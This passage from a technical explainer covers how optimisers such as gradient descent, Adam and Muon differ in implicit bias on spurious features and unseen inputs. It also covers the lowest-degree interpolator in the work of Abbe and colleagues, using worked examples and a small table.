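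The adaptive fit goes wrong because it treats the constant features as being as important as the label. They are only weakly related to the targets, since there are slightly more positive examples than negative ones, but the sign of the relationship is all that counts. In training, the five unique features compensate for this. Gradient descent classifies every new example correctly for any training set with at least one example of each class. (The formula in the paper is for three unique features per negative example instead of five, and it lacks a minus sign, but the conclusion is right.)

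Wilson and colleagues chose this example to be extreme, and different true weights would favour the adaptive fit. If both true weights were 0.5 in the example with input [1,3], Adam would recover them exactly and gradient descent would not. In their experiments on four image and language tasks, gradient descent methods predicted new data better than adaptive methods, even when the adaptive methods had lower training loss.

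### Adam, Muon and spurious features

More recent experiments on spurious features have often favoured Adam. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, found that Adam did better than stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on six data sets with spurious correlations. For four of these, including Waterbirds and CelebA, they measured accuracy on the group where the model did worst.

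The theory concerns a small ReLU network and two classes of points in the plane. The negative class forms one cluster on the left, and the positive class forms two on the right, one above the other. The horizontal position alone separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent and uses both the horizontal and vertical positions. Gradient descent learns a straight boundary from the horizontal position, which has the larger gradients. Sign descent, which is Adam without its running averages, moves the weights for both positions equally and learns a bent boundary. Under some further conditions, the bent boundary makes fewer errors.

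The proofs use gradients averaged over unlimited data, so the training data determine everything. They show that Adam is biased towards different solutions from gradient descent, but not that those solutions are better in unseen directions. Vasudeva and colleagues also say they don't recommend one optimiser for every case.

Muon, an optimiser that DeepSeek-V4 and other recent language models use, applies a similar idea to whole matrices. It splits the gradient of a weight matrix into components of different strengths (the singular value decomposition), then sets all the strengths to 1. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes the effect on two-layer linear networks. When the weights start small, gradient descent learns the components one at a time, strongest first. A simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same speed, so it finishes the weakest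 first.

Whether this helps with a spurious feature depends on which feature is stronger. Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, in a position that revealed the label, and tested the networks on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon because SGD learned the digit first. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better. The comparison uses each network's peak accuracy during training, and finding that peak requires test images without the pixel, which people often don't have.

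Another of their experiments bears more directly on unseen directions. A linear network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, with the same simple task for every pairing. It was trained on 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted these perfectly, but only SGD also solved the other 35. The shared layer trained with SGD had a rank of about 4, the dimension of the underlying task, while the one trained with simplified Muon had a much higher effective rank. A preference for few components was the right assumption here because the same task applied to every pairing.

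Batch size can change the preference too, because smaller batches make the gradient noisier. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that this noise can make Muon behave more like gradient descent. Without noise, gradients of 0.1 and 0.2 both have sign 1. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 before taking the sign, the signs average 0.08 and 0.16, so the stronger feature moves about twice as fast, as it does under gradient descent.

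In their experiments, smaller batches led Muon to learn representations of lower effective rank in vision and language models. For diagonal linear networks of depth L that start from very small weights, they derive a preference for small ℓ_r norms with r = 1 + 1/L (1.5 at depth two), while gradient descent favours a small ℓ₁ norm. Noise from small batches doesn't always restore learning in order of strength, though. Dragutinović and colleagues trained simplified Muon in batches, and it still failed on the 35 unseen pairings.

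### The lowest-degree fit

Nonlinear models must also make predictions on inputs unlike any in training. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, study this for functions of d variables that are each 1 or −1. Training includes every input outside an unseen part of the input space, so the only open question is what the model predicts there.

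Any such function can be written in exactly one way as a constant plus a weighted sum of products of different inputs, such as x₀, x₀x₁ or x₁x₂x₃. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. Perfect fits are ranked by their total squared coefficients at each degree, starting with the highest degree. Of two fits, the one with the smaller total at the first degree where their totals differ ranks ahead. The lowest-degree interpolator is the perfect fit that ranks first, and it is always unique.

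Suppose the target is x₀x₁ and training never includes an input with x₀ = x₁ = −1. The product (1 − x₀)(1 − x₁) is zero for every training input, so we can subtract it without changing the fit:

x₀x₁ − (1 − x₀)(1 − x₁) = x₀ + x₁ − 1.

This has degree 1, and it is the lowest-degree interpolator.

| x₀ | x₁ | Target x₀x₁ | Lowest-degree fit x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
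| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 (unseen) | 1 | −3 |

For the unseen input, the prediction has the wrong sign and lies outside the range of the target.

This preference is a limiting case of the weighted norms used for the waves. Here the four features are the constant, x₀, x₁ and x₀x₁. With equal prior variances, the best guess for the unseen input is 0. If the variance for x₀x₁ is a tenth of the others, the guess is about −2.1, and it approaches −3 as that variance falls to zero.

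The same preference explains some failures on longer inputs. Suppose short inputs are long ones with the extra entries fixed at 1. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the lowest-degree interpolator then does not depend on the extra entries. If a fit did use them, replacing them with 1 would lower its degrees and still match the training data. If the target depends on the extra entries, the lowest-degree interpolator must therefore be wrong on some longer inputs.

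### Where the preference is proved and where it is only observed

Abbe and colleagues prove the preference for lower-degree products in random features models trained from zero by gradient descent. Their proof assumes that the target depends on a fixed number of inputs, while the total number of inputs d and the number of random features both grow without limit. In these models, a product of degree m has a prior variance of order 1/dᵐ, so the fit penalises higher degrees more. Ignoring constant factors, the prediction for the unseen input in the example above would be −2.5 at d = 15 and −2.9 at d = 100.

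The proof also requires a suitable activation function. Squaring doesn't work, because the variances it gives to single inputs and to products of two inputs are of the same order. With ReLU, the preference holds in a weaker form.

For linear networks, the proofs cover only the case where one input, x_k, always equals 1 in training and so is indistinguishable from the constant. Ordinary linear regression from zero splits the weight equally between the two. Diagonal networks with at least two layers, starting from very small weights, put almost all of it on the constant, because the constant's gradient is large from the start while the gradients for the input weights begin near zero. Abbe and colleagues prove the same for fully connected networks with two layers, under a condition on the starting weights, and conjecture it for deeper ones. If the true weight on x_k is a, the squared error at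 x_k = −1 is 4a² for these networks and a² for ordinary regression.

The evidence on transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained encoder-only transformers, in which every position can use information from every other, on three functions of 15 inputs. The trained models were very close to the lowest-degree fit. Ordinary networks with four hidden layers had a weaker bias toward that fit and kept part of the higher-degree solution.

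The preference for low-degree fits sometimes disappears. A transformer almost recovered the target x₀x₁x₂x₃, even though x₀ was always 1 in training, when there were no other inputs. Adding a few irrelevant inputs brought the preference back. The preference also depended on the position of the fixed input in transformers where each position can use only itself and earlier ones, with no separate information about position. For the target x₀x₁, these models learned 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁ on average when x₀ was fixed at 1, and almost exactly x₀, the lowest-degree fit, when x₁ was fixed instead.
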